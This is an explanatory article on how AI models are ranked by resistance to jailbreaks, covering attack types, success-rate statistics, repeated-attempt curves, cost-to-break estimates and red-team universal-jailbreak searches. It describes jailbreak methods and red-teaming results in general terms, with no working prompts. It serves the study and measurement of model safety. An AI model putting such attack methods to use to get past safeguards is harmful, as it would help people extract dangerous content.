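# How much a few jailbreak attack types reveal about which AI model is most robust

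## How models are ranked by their resistance to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input crafted to make an AI model comply with a request it should refuse. Jailbreaks mostly target large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making a chemical weapon, and many also add filters that screen what users send in and what the model sends back. People have been getting past these defences since the early days of ChatGPT. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, catalogues 34 attacks published between 2023 and 2025.

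Researchers call a model more robust when jailbreaks succeed against it less often. Some models are much easier to jailbreak than others, and a company choosing a model or a government worried about misuse would want to know which ones. Researchers therefore rank models by how well they resisted jailbreaks in a test.

Such tables are fairly new. In November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues published an early standard safety ranking of 24 models in *HELM Safety*. They first looked for public results for those models on HarmBench, a list of harmful requests they had chosen to measure how well jailbreaking works. Three models had a current result, three had a result only for an earlier version, and the other 18 had none. To fill this gap, they ran every model on the same five benchmarks (standard tests with fixed questions and scoring). The benchmarks differed greatly in size. One had 58,492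 questions about social bias, while HarmBench supplied 321 requests and another had 100 unsafe prompts.

### From a list of requests to an ordered table

HarmBench is a useful example because testers have used it in two quite different ways. It starts with a list of requests, each describing one harmful task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, which reports results for each one, lists 400 requests on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm.

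In the original HarmBench evaluation, the testers applied 16 attack methods to these requests before sending them to a model. Xu and colleagues describe this step in general form. An attack applies a transformation T to the request x, and the model M receives T(x) and produces the response M(T(x)). A judge then returns true or false, according to whether the response fulfils the harmful purpose of x. The judge compares the response with x and never sees T(x), because an attack may have changed the wording so much that the purpose is hard to recognise.

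There are dozens of attack methods, but they fall into a few broad types. One-shot persuasion uses a single message to argue that the model should comply. Fixed templates and encodings surround the request with ready-made text or write it in an unusual form. In automated search, a program tries many variants and adjusts them in response to refusals. Multi-turn conversation works toward the harmful task over several messages. Xu and colleagues use a finer classification with seven types, but more than two thirds of the attacks in their catalogue belong to just three of them. A ranking based on a dozen attacks can therefore easily cover very few types.

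Some attacks need the model's internal parameters, which the developers of closed models do not release. A ranking that tests closed and open models with the same attacks is therefore also limited to methods that work through the ordinary interface, as most of the attacks in the catalogue do.

A ranking usually produces many thousands of responses, too many for a few people to read, so most testers have a program or another language model judge them. Judges can differ, but most rankings report results from only one. Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard*, which awards gold, silver and bronze to the models with the lowest scores, reports results separately under four judges. One follows fixed rules, and the other three use the same judging procedure with different language models. Readers can therefore check whether the results hold when the judge changes.

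The second use of HarmBench shows that, depending on these steps, two tables can carry its name and measure different things. A later version of HELM Safety sent the same kind of list to 81 models without any attack and used its own classifier as judge. This produced 32,400 responses, one for each pairing of a model with a request. The test measures whether a model refuses a harmful request made outright. That is useful to know, but a model could pass and still fail against all 16 of the original attack methods. Stanford AIMS Lab also marks this version as saturated, which usually means that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the models well.

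For each model and each attack type, the tester divides the number of successful attempts by the total number of attempts to get the attack success rate. A lower rate means a more robust model. The tester then averages each model's rates and sorts the models by that average. The table below shows this with invented figures for three imaginary models, 200 requests and four attack types.

| Model | Persuasion | Templates and encodings | Automated search | Conversation | Average | Place |
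|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 2% | 10% | 24% | 10% | 1 |
| B | 6% | 12% | 15% | 15% | 12% | 2 |
| C | 3% | 1% | 30% | 22% | 14% | 3 |

Model A comes first. If the testers had skipped automated search because it is expensive to run and averaged the other three columns, Model C would have scored 8.7%, A 10% and B 11%. The same models would have ranked differently, with C moving from last place to first.

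Using a plain average is also a choice, because it gives each attack type the same weight, whereas pooling all the attempts would give the most weight to whichever type the testers ran most often. An average can also hide a wide gap between a model's results on different attack types. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a vendor's report on 15 models, suggests that organisations review by hand any model whose single-turn and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Xu and colleagues object to reducing results to a success rate, because two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, and an attack with a high rate may fail when someone repeats it. A few rankings use a different measure. FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ranked four models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

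### Two rankings in December 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests run by Gray Swan, a security company. It includes 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Two of the benchmarks are jailbreak rankings, one for requests for help with chemical weapons and one for biological weapons, and each covers 54 models. The attacks are either single-turn or multi-turn. A model's score is the chance that a single attempt to jailbreak it succeeds.

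Among three models released in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%. On the biological benchmark they scored 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. The order is the same on both, which is some evidence that it does not depend on the subject of the requests. It is weaker evidence that the order would hold under different attacks, because both benchmarks use single-turn and multi-turn attacks from the same company.

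The tracker's home page doesn't give the number of requests behind these percentages, the number of distinct attacks within the two kinds, a rule for combining single-turn and multi-turn results, or a margin of error. By contrast, its entry for a different benchmark, on agents that cheat at their tasks, lists the score as a mean over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in the training data for new models. That is a good reason, since a model trained on the test would look more robust than it is, but the privacy also prevents outsiders from checking how varied the items are.

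The attacks come from public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. The latest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and ranked 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest, at 11.4%. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 succeeded. That many attempts don't by themselves settle the ranking, because they are not all independent. They came from 4,508 people, only 1,179 of whom ever succeeded, and a person who finds an attack that works has every reason to use it again. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one independent observation. This could be the attempt, the request, the attack type or, here, perhaps the person.

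The other ranking, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, is newer and broader. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, launched it on 1 December 2026 in *Toward a safer future* (2026) to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index covered 56 models at launch, 26 of which appeared on the main chart. Its score draws on five evaluations. Four are public and appear as FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques, so it targets jailbreaks most directly.

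The index measures both robustness and willingness to answer harmless requests. A model that refused everything would be perfectly robust but useless, so Artificial Analysis also sends each model harmless requests of the same general kind and counts how often it answers them. The score is a weighted mean of the two rates, with refusals of harmful requests counting for more. If, for example, those refusals counted double, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 86.7. A model with 90% on both would score 90 and rank higher, despite failing to refuse twice as many harmful requests. That ranking makes sense in a guide for buyers, but it would mislead someone using the table to find the model that is hardest to jailbreak.

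Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is meant to imitate a motivated attacker, who can download an open model and leave the filters off. That seems right for judging risk, but it means that some rows of the table may describe a model with its filters and others a model without them. A gap between two such rows could come entirely from the filters.

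### What a gap between two models can mean

In the invented table, automated search succeeded on 10% of attempts against model A and 15% against model B. With one attempt at each of 200 requests, that is 20 successes against A and 30 against B. Is A really more robust than B against this type of attack?

The 200 requests are a sample of the harmful things that people might ask. The true value is the rate that testers would find if they could try every such request. Later sections call this the target quantity, and statisticians call it the estimand. The measured 10% is an estimate of it, and a different sample of 200 requests would have given a slightly different estimate.

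The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to random sampling. For a rate p measured on n independent requests, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For model A, that is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9/200, or about 2.1 percentage points, and for model B it is about 2.5 points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many requests.

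A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 5.8% to 14.2% for A and 10.1% to 19.9% for B. If testers repeated the whole test many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value.

Comparing the models requires the standard error of the gap between them. If the two samples are independent, this is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here 3.3 points. The 5-point gap therefore has a confidence interval from −1.5 to 11.5 points, which includes zero and small gaps in B's favour.

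The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap of at least 5 points in either direction if A and B had the same true rate. Here it is about 0.13. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equally robust, because the calculation assumes that they are.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that A and B are equal, because the test may have been too small to detect the difference. Power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when there is a real gap of a given size. If the true rates are 10% and 15%, a test with 200 requests per model has a power of about 33%, so it would miss the gap about two times in three. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take about 680 requests per model.

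This calculation assumes that the two models received separate sets of requests. In most rankings they receive the same requests, and a calculation that accounts for this is usually somewhat more precise.

On the tracker's chemical benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%. If each figure came from 500 independent attempts, two equally robust models would show a gap that large about 29% of the time by chance. With 5,000 attempts each, they would do so less than 0.1% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the percentages alone, so it is important for a ranking to report its attempt counts or confidence intervals.

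Even then, the intervals would cover only the uncertainty from sampling requests, not from the choice of attack types. In the invented table, dropping one attack type reversed the ranking, and standard errors calculated from the requests would not have shown that this could happen.

Such a table shows that A gave way less often than B to these attacks, on these requests and by this judge's count. Claiming that A would do so again with fresh requests of the same sort requires standard errors and enough requests. People want to go further and claim that A would hold out better than B against attacks the testers did not run, or that A is the most robust of all 54 models. How far can a table with two attack types support claims like those, or one with six, or with forty?

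## What "most robust" can mean

Which model is most robust depends on what "robust" means. A company that wants to know how often everyday misuse of its chatbot will succeed needs an average success rate. A government worried about one determined attacker needs to know how well the best attack works, or how much that attacker would have to spend. The ranking of two models can reverse from one measure to another, even when testers know every success rate exactly.

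### Four target quantities

Let p(m, a) be the true success rate of attack type a against model m. This is the chance that one attempt of that type succeeds on a request drawn at random from all requests of interest. We can define at least four measures of robustness from these rates.

The tested average is the mean of p(m, a) over the k attack types in the test, or (1/k) Σ p(m, a). Most rankings estimate this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) explicitly treats the success rate as an estimate of vulnerability to one fixed set of attacks. A bigger test makes this estimate more accurate, but it still covers only those attacks.

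The population average is the mean over a wider population of attacks, Σ w(a) p(m, a), where w(a) is the share of attack type a in the population. The population might be all the jailbreaks people will try next year. Someone has to specify the population, because different shares give different averages.

The worst case is max p(m, a), the success rate of the strongest attack, whether or not anyone has tested it.

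The cost to break a model is the effort or money an attacker needs to succeed once. If attempts are independent and each attempt of type a costs c(a), the attacker needs 1/p(m, a) attempts on average, so the expected cost is c(a)/p(m, a). An attacker who knew all the rates would pick the type with the lowest expected cost.

In a new example, again with two imaginary models called A and B, only four attack types exist. The attacks succeed against A at rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 40%, and against B at 12% each.

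| Target quantity | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested average | 10.75% | 12% | A |
| Population average, if the fourth type makes up 40% of attacks | 16.6% | 12% | B |
| Worst case | 40% | 12% | B |
| Cost to break, if the fourth type costs $10 an attempt and the others $1 | $25 | $8.33 | A |

Small changes in the assumptions change which model is more robust. By the population average, A is more robust until the fourth type makes up about 28% of attacks, and B is more robust above that share. If an attempt of the fourth type cost less than $3.33, B would be the more expensive model to break. The result also depends on what the attacker knows. If every attempt costs $1, an attacker who knows about the fourth type breaks A for $2.50 on average, but one who picks a type at random each time spends an average of $9.30 on A and $8.33 on B.

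None of these reversals comes from sampling error, so testing more requests would not remove them.

### What makes two success rates comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about safety rest on rates that estimate different things. They compare jailbreak tests with medical trials, where survival rates are estimates of how future patients would fare. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another, however many patients took part.

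They set two conditions for comparing success rates. It must make sense to compare the target quantities, and each measured rate must validly measure its target. A confidence interval doesn't guarantee that either condition is met.

To state a target quantity, testers need a threat model, a description of the attack they have in mind. Chouldechova and colleagues divide it into three parts: the goals, which are a distribution D of harmful requests; the conditions, which are the attacker's resources, information and constraints; and the success criterion s, a rule that defines which responses count as harmful. The judge only approximates s. In the notation of the previous section, the target for a single attempt is the probability that s(M(T(x)), x) = 1 when x comes from D. Testers must also choose how to combine several attempts on the same request into one result.

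Their clearest example of comparing unlike measurements comes from an earlier study, which reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. For the first method, the testers generated 392 responses to each request, using 49 model settings, and judged the most promising one. For the second, they generated one response. If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 of them have a 98% chance of including at least one that is. The gap in success rates therefore can't show which method is better.

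Another comparison needed a stronger baseline. A large study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but tried the unaltered requests only once each. On Llama 2 7B, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied responses, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of the best jailbreak's advantage may have come from the extra tries.

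Some of the supposedly harmful requests in that study were also mild, such as those asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A ranking based on requests like these penalizes models for being sensibly helpful. Such requests also undermine comparisons between topics, because a higher success rate on adult content than on crime may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder.

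Most of these examples compare attacks, but the same faults can affect a comparison of models. Comparing one developer's figure for a single attempt with another's for the best of ten would repeat the first mistake. Using the same attack and the same number of tries may not be enough to make the comparison fair. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports experiments on seven models and three attacks in which the success rate of a fixed attack rose or fell substantially with the state of the model, such as the context it already had. Identical procedures can also give an unfair result if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

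### How repeated attempts change the quantity

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They also sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and used a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The judge counted no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it counted a success on half the requests.

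The success rate for one attempt does not determine the rate for many, because some requests are easier to break than others. Suppose the single-attempt rate is 10%. If every request has a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt, 50 attempts will break 99.5% of them. If one request in ten always breaks and the others never do, 50 attempts will break only 10%. Every other case with independent attempts lies between these two.

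This matters for Gray Swan's tracker, which scores models on a single attempt. After 50 independent attempts per request, GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on the chemical benchmark could become anything from 1.4% to 51%, and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% anything from 5.7% to 95%. Because these ranges overlap, the tracker's scores alone can't show which model would better resist an attacker who tries 50 times.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that did worse on a single attempt was ahead after 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

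Running 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues worked out how to predict the result from fewer. They assume that θ, the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given request, varies between requests according to a Beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and its two parameters, α and β, set its shape. After a large number of attempts N on each request, the share of requests that no attempt has broken is approximately C × N^(−α), where C depends on α and β but not on N.

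The more requests have a θ close to zero, the smaller α is and the more slowly the success rate grows. If α is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of unbroken requests to about 40% of what it was. If half the requests were unbroken after 100 attempts, about a fifth would be unbroken after 1,000.

The method worked well on 159 HarmBench requests, across all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request as unbreakable if all 100 attempts failed, so it tends to predict too few successes. Feng and colleagues also ran their calculation backwards to estimate how many attempts an attacker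 needs. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that breaking 95% of the requests would take 466 attempts per request, and the true figure was 484.

However, allowing many attempts makes models harder to rank. At 1,000 attempts, 10 of the 12 attack success rates were above 87%, which left little room for differences between models.

Such predictions also have limits. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to another attack and found that a single Beta curve did not fit. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt, while many never broke in 100. A Beta distribution gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero, so it implies that every request will break eventually. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) identifies another limit, which comes from using a finite list of requests. After enough attempts, the hardest request on the list largely determines the rest of the curve, which then no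 longer describes the wider population of requests. A longer list delays this but does not prevent it.

An attacker who needs a dependable method may care about the chance that all N attempts succeed, rather than the chance that at least one does. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures the chance that all succeed. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, making five attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 92%, which makes the model look weaker, but lowers the chance that all five succeed to 1%, which makes it look stronger.

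Survival analysis also takes into account how many attempts it took to break the model on each request. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, applied it to three small open models, sending each of 60 HarmBench requests up to ten times in identical words. Let T be the number of the first successful attempt. The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the share of requests the model has still resisted after t attempts. If the model resists all ten attempts, T is greater than ten but otherwise unknown, and statisticians call the observation censored. The method uses these cases without assuming that the model would have resisted forever.

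After ten attempts, Phi-3 Mini had resisted every attempt on 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for Llama 3.2 and 93% for Qwen 3. Topol used the standard log-rank test to compare the models' full survival curves. Phi-3 Mini differed clearly from each of the others (p < 0.0001), but Llama and Qwen did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.48). The test therefore identified the least robust of the three models but not the most robust.

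Topol also calculated the hazard, which is the chance that a request succeeds on attempt t if all earlier attempts failed. Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over time. In the first five attempts, 43% of requests succeeded, but only 16% of the remaining ones did in the next five. The easiest requests succeed first and leave the harder ones, so the hazard would fall even if each request's chance of success never changed. The decline therefore doesn't require Topol's suggested explanation, that the model's safeguards weaken during the early attempts.

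*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the same mathematics but counts different strategies instead of repeats. It summarises each model by the area under the curve of requests broken so far, which is larger when breaks come early. This measure is closer to an attacker's effort, but it also depends on the order in which testers try the strategies. A model vulnerable to only one strategy does worse if that strategy comes first.

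### What it costs to break a model

Counting attempts doesn't reflect how much effort each one takes. *TRACE* (2026) instead divides the average effort per request by the success rate, which gives the average effort per success in whatever unit the testers use. If attackers spend $2 per request and succeed on 10% of requests, each success costs $20 on average.

FAR.AI's leaderboard puts a price on a more demanding kind of attack, the universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard*, its technical report (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), defines this as a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. An attacker could reuse it for most questions in the domain. Neither model in the example above would count as broken by this standard, since even the 40% attack falls well short.

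Timm and colleagues built their candidate jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques. They drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, spread evenly over 23 core strategies. They are among the few testers who have specified the population their attacks came from. They tested every candidate on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that passed again went on to the full set of 72.

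The headline cost is the money spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The search found 63 against Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the report gives only a lower bound of about $14,200 for those two models.

The lower bound comes from the statistical rule of three. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. An attacker searching in the same way would then need to try at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same bound, so the results don't show which of them is more robust.

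Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops after finding one universal jailbreak. They multiply four quantities:

cost = (price per attempt) × (attempts per candidate) × (candidates tried before a success) × (correction for near-duplicates)

The attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on 103, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from 75% with 80% power. The last factor raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks are mostly variations on one idea, because the attacker has fewer distinct methods.

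On this measure, Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 to break in four of the five domains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581. In biology, the search found no universal jailbreak against any of the four models, so all four have the same lower bound on cost. The leaderboard therefore doesn't rank the models on biological weapons, one of the domains that governments worry about most, although its overall order is clear.

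The ranking of the models held up when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, but the dollar amounts changed a lot. Without the screening step, for example, the median cost across domains rose from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. The ranking of the domains was less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a headline cost of $24 for Grok in cyber, its weakest domain, but on the second measure cyber cost $206 and was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke.

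These costs also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

### The case for the worst case

Many security researchers would judge a model by the strongest attack, because attackers get to choose. If three attack types work 1% of the time and a fourth works 40%, people will share the fourth and stop using the others. Model A's tested average of 10.75% would then be lower than the success rate of almost every attacker. In the formula for the population average, the shares w(a) grow for whichever attacks succeed.

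*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) supports this view. It tested published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, adapting the attacks to each defence. Original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study did not rank models, but a ranking based on a fixed set of attacks can likewise reward a model for resisting attacks that a serious attacker would have abandoned.

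Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "the strongest attack". The first is the success rate of the best single attack used on every request. The second is the share of requests that at least one attack can break, where the attacker can use a different attack for each. If two attacks each break half the requests, but opposite halves, the best single attack scores 50%, while an attacker who can switch between them scores 100%. The second figure can never be lower than the first, and both tend to rise as testers add attacks, so comparing one model's maximum over five attacks with another's over 50 would be unfair to the second model.

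The main objection to the worst-case view is that nobody can test every attack. The highest success rate in a test is only a lower bound on the true maximum over all attacks, which could be as high as 100%. In the example, if the four attack types are only the ones known so far, A's true maximum is at least 40% and B's is at least 12%, but B's could still be 90%. The result would show that A has a serious weakness, but not that B is more robust.

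Sampling error, by contrast, tends to inflate the measured maximum. If four attack types all have a true success rate of 12% and testers measure each on 200 separate requests, the highest of the four measured rates will average about 14.4%, because it comes from whichever attack happened to get the luckiest sample. The measured maximum can therefore overstate the highest true rate among the tested attacks and still be far below the rate an untested attack would achieve.

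For costs, the bound is reversed, because the cost of the cheapest known attack on a model is an upper limit on the true minimum. Grok's $58 is therefore good evidence that it is weak against an attacker with the right tools. The $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower limit only for someone who searches at random through the same pool. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, although they say these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. A better method might break either model for less.

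Testers can measure a more modest version of the worst case by giving the same skilled people the same time and budget for each model and comparing the strongest attacks they find. FAR.AI took a step in this direction by having an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, design 500 candidate jailbreaks by hand. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The red-teamer did not tailor the candidates to any particular model. Doing so would come closer to the worst case, though the result would still depend on who was searching and for how long.

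## How precisely one attack type measures a model

Even with a fixed attack type and target quantity, the measured success rate can differ from the true one because the tester uses only a sample of requests, a model may answer the same request differently each time, and the judge makes mistakes. Adding requests reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct for a judge that is harsher on one model than on another.

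### The range one rate leaves open

If an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 requests, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 15.9%. That formula treats errors in both directions as equally likely, which is a poor approximation when successes are few. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in n independent tries. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 10 or more successes would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer would. For 10 successes in 100 tries, the interval is 4.9% to 17.6%.

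Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common lists of harmful requests typically contain 100 to 500 items, and that some studies used only 40 or 50 of them. Even with 400 requests, the length of the HarmBench list, a measured attack success rate of 10% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 7% to 13%.

### How many requests a comparison needs

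A tester planning to compare two models can work out in advance how many requests would give the test enough power. If each model gets its own sample, a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

requests per model, where p_A and p_B are the true success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

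| True rates of the two models | Requests per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 1.4% and 2.3% | 3,500 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,150 |

The size of the gap affects the number of requests needed the most, because the formula squares it. The fourth row uses the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on Gray Swan's chemical benchmark. If those were the true rates, confirming the models' order would take several times as many requests as any of the usual lists contains.

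When one model's attack success rate is 10%, a test with 100 requests per model has 80% power to detect another model's higher rate only if that rate is at least about 25%. With 500 requests per model, the threshold falls to about 16%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight test sets to detect a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power was 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 requests and 22.6% with the 520 requests of AdvBench, another widely used list, so either test would miss the fall about four times in five.

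Beyer and colleagues acknowledge a reasonable case for short lists of requests. Some attack types take a lot of computation, and one standard automated search runs the model about 256,000 times for a single request. Fifty requests were also enough to show that attacks adapted to each model could succeed nearly every time. Short lists can therefore identify a weak model with little computation, but they are much less useful for ranking the strongest ones, whose rates differ by a point or two. All these sample sizes are for one comparison chosen in advance. A table that compares every pair of models needs more requests, as a later section explains.

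### Giving both models the same requests

When both models receive the same list of n requests, only the requests that break one model but not the other help to separate them. If d is the share of such requests and g is the gap between the two success rates, the standard error of the gap is the square root of (d − g²)/n.

In the first section's invented example, automated search succeeded on 20 of 200 requests against model A and 30 of 200 against model B. Suppose 10 of these requests broke both models, 10 broke only A and 20 broke only B. The models then differ on 15% of requests, and the standard error of the gap is 2.7 points instead of 3.3. The confidence interval becomes −0.3 to 10.3 points instead of −1.5 to 11.5, which is narrower but still just includes zero.

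When both models are tested on the same requests, the number needed for 80% power is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²)/g², where d is the share of requests on which the models differ and g is the gap between their true rates. For true rates of 10% and 15%, that is about 460 requests if the models differ on 15% of them, compared with 680 for separate samples. The reduction depends on how often the same requests break both models. If every request that breaks A also breaks B, the models differ on only 5% of requests, and about 150 are enough. If their outcomes are unrelated, they differ on 22%, and the tester needs 680 again.

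Pairing probably helps most when the models are similar. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten responses to each of 10,329 jailbreaks from each of 20 open models. A jailbreak's average score on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented ordinary text similarly. Two versions of one developer's model may therefore fail on many of the same requests, so pairing could help measure the gap between them, which is often small.

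Readers can't do this calculation from a table of success rates, because the table doesn't contain d. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests that developers who compare models publish the pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

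### What a clean sheet can prove

The most robust models sometimes resist every attempt. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong because attacks that occasionally succeed could all fail by luck in a given test. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, the rule of three that FAR.AI used for its cost bounds. For no successes in 520 requests, the upper limit is 0.57%.

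Whether such a result is reassuring depends on the rate one is worried about. Kaur compares two possibilities, a success rate of p and a rate half as high. A clean sheet multiplies the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

The closer Λ is to 1, the less anyone should change their mind. The table applies this to 520 requests.

| Higher rate, p | Chance that a model with this rate passes cleanly | Factor by which a clean sheet cuts its odds | Requests needed to cut its odds tenfold |
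|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |

Someone who starts out thinking that success rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely should give the 1% rate a probability of about 7% after a test in which every attack fails. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. Kaur concludes that existing lists are adequate for common failures and far too short for rare ones. If a tester can send at most 100,000 requests, a test with no successful attacks can't even halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate is below about 0.0014%, and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

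One successful attack can be more informative than none about whether a model's failure rate is p or half of p, but only when failures are rare. With 520 requests, the two results are equally informative when p is about 0.13%, and one success is more informative when p is lower. When p is 1%, one success is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times and a model with a 0.5% rate would fail two or three times.

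Kaur's derivation requires independent trials, so an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run only one trial. In an illustration with invented rates, one such campaign, which would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, is still as informative as about 4,400 ordinary requests. A campaign that broke both kinds equally often would provide no evidence about whether a model is safe, however high its success rate.

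Two models with no successful attacks tie in a ranking. If none of 520 requests succeeds against model A, at least six must succeed against model B for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the models were equally robust, all six successes would fall on the same model with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. With five successes, the probability is 6.3%. One, two or three successes are therefore too few to rank a model below those with none.

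### Similar requests and repeated responses

Many requests on the standard lists are near-copies of each other, and a model that refuses one version will often refuse the next. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another on the list, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from a test of school mathematics. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at the same threshold.

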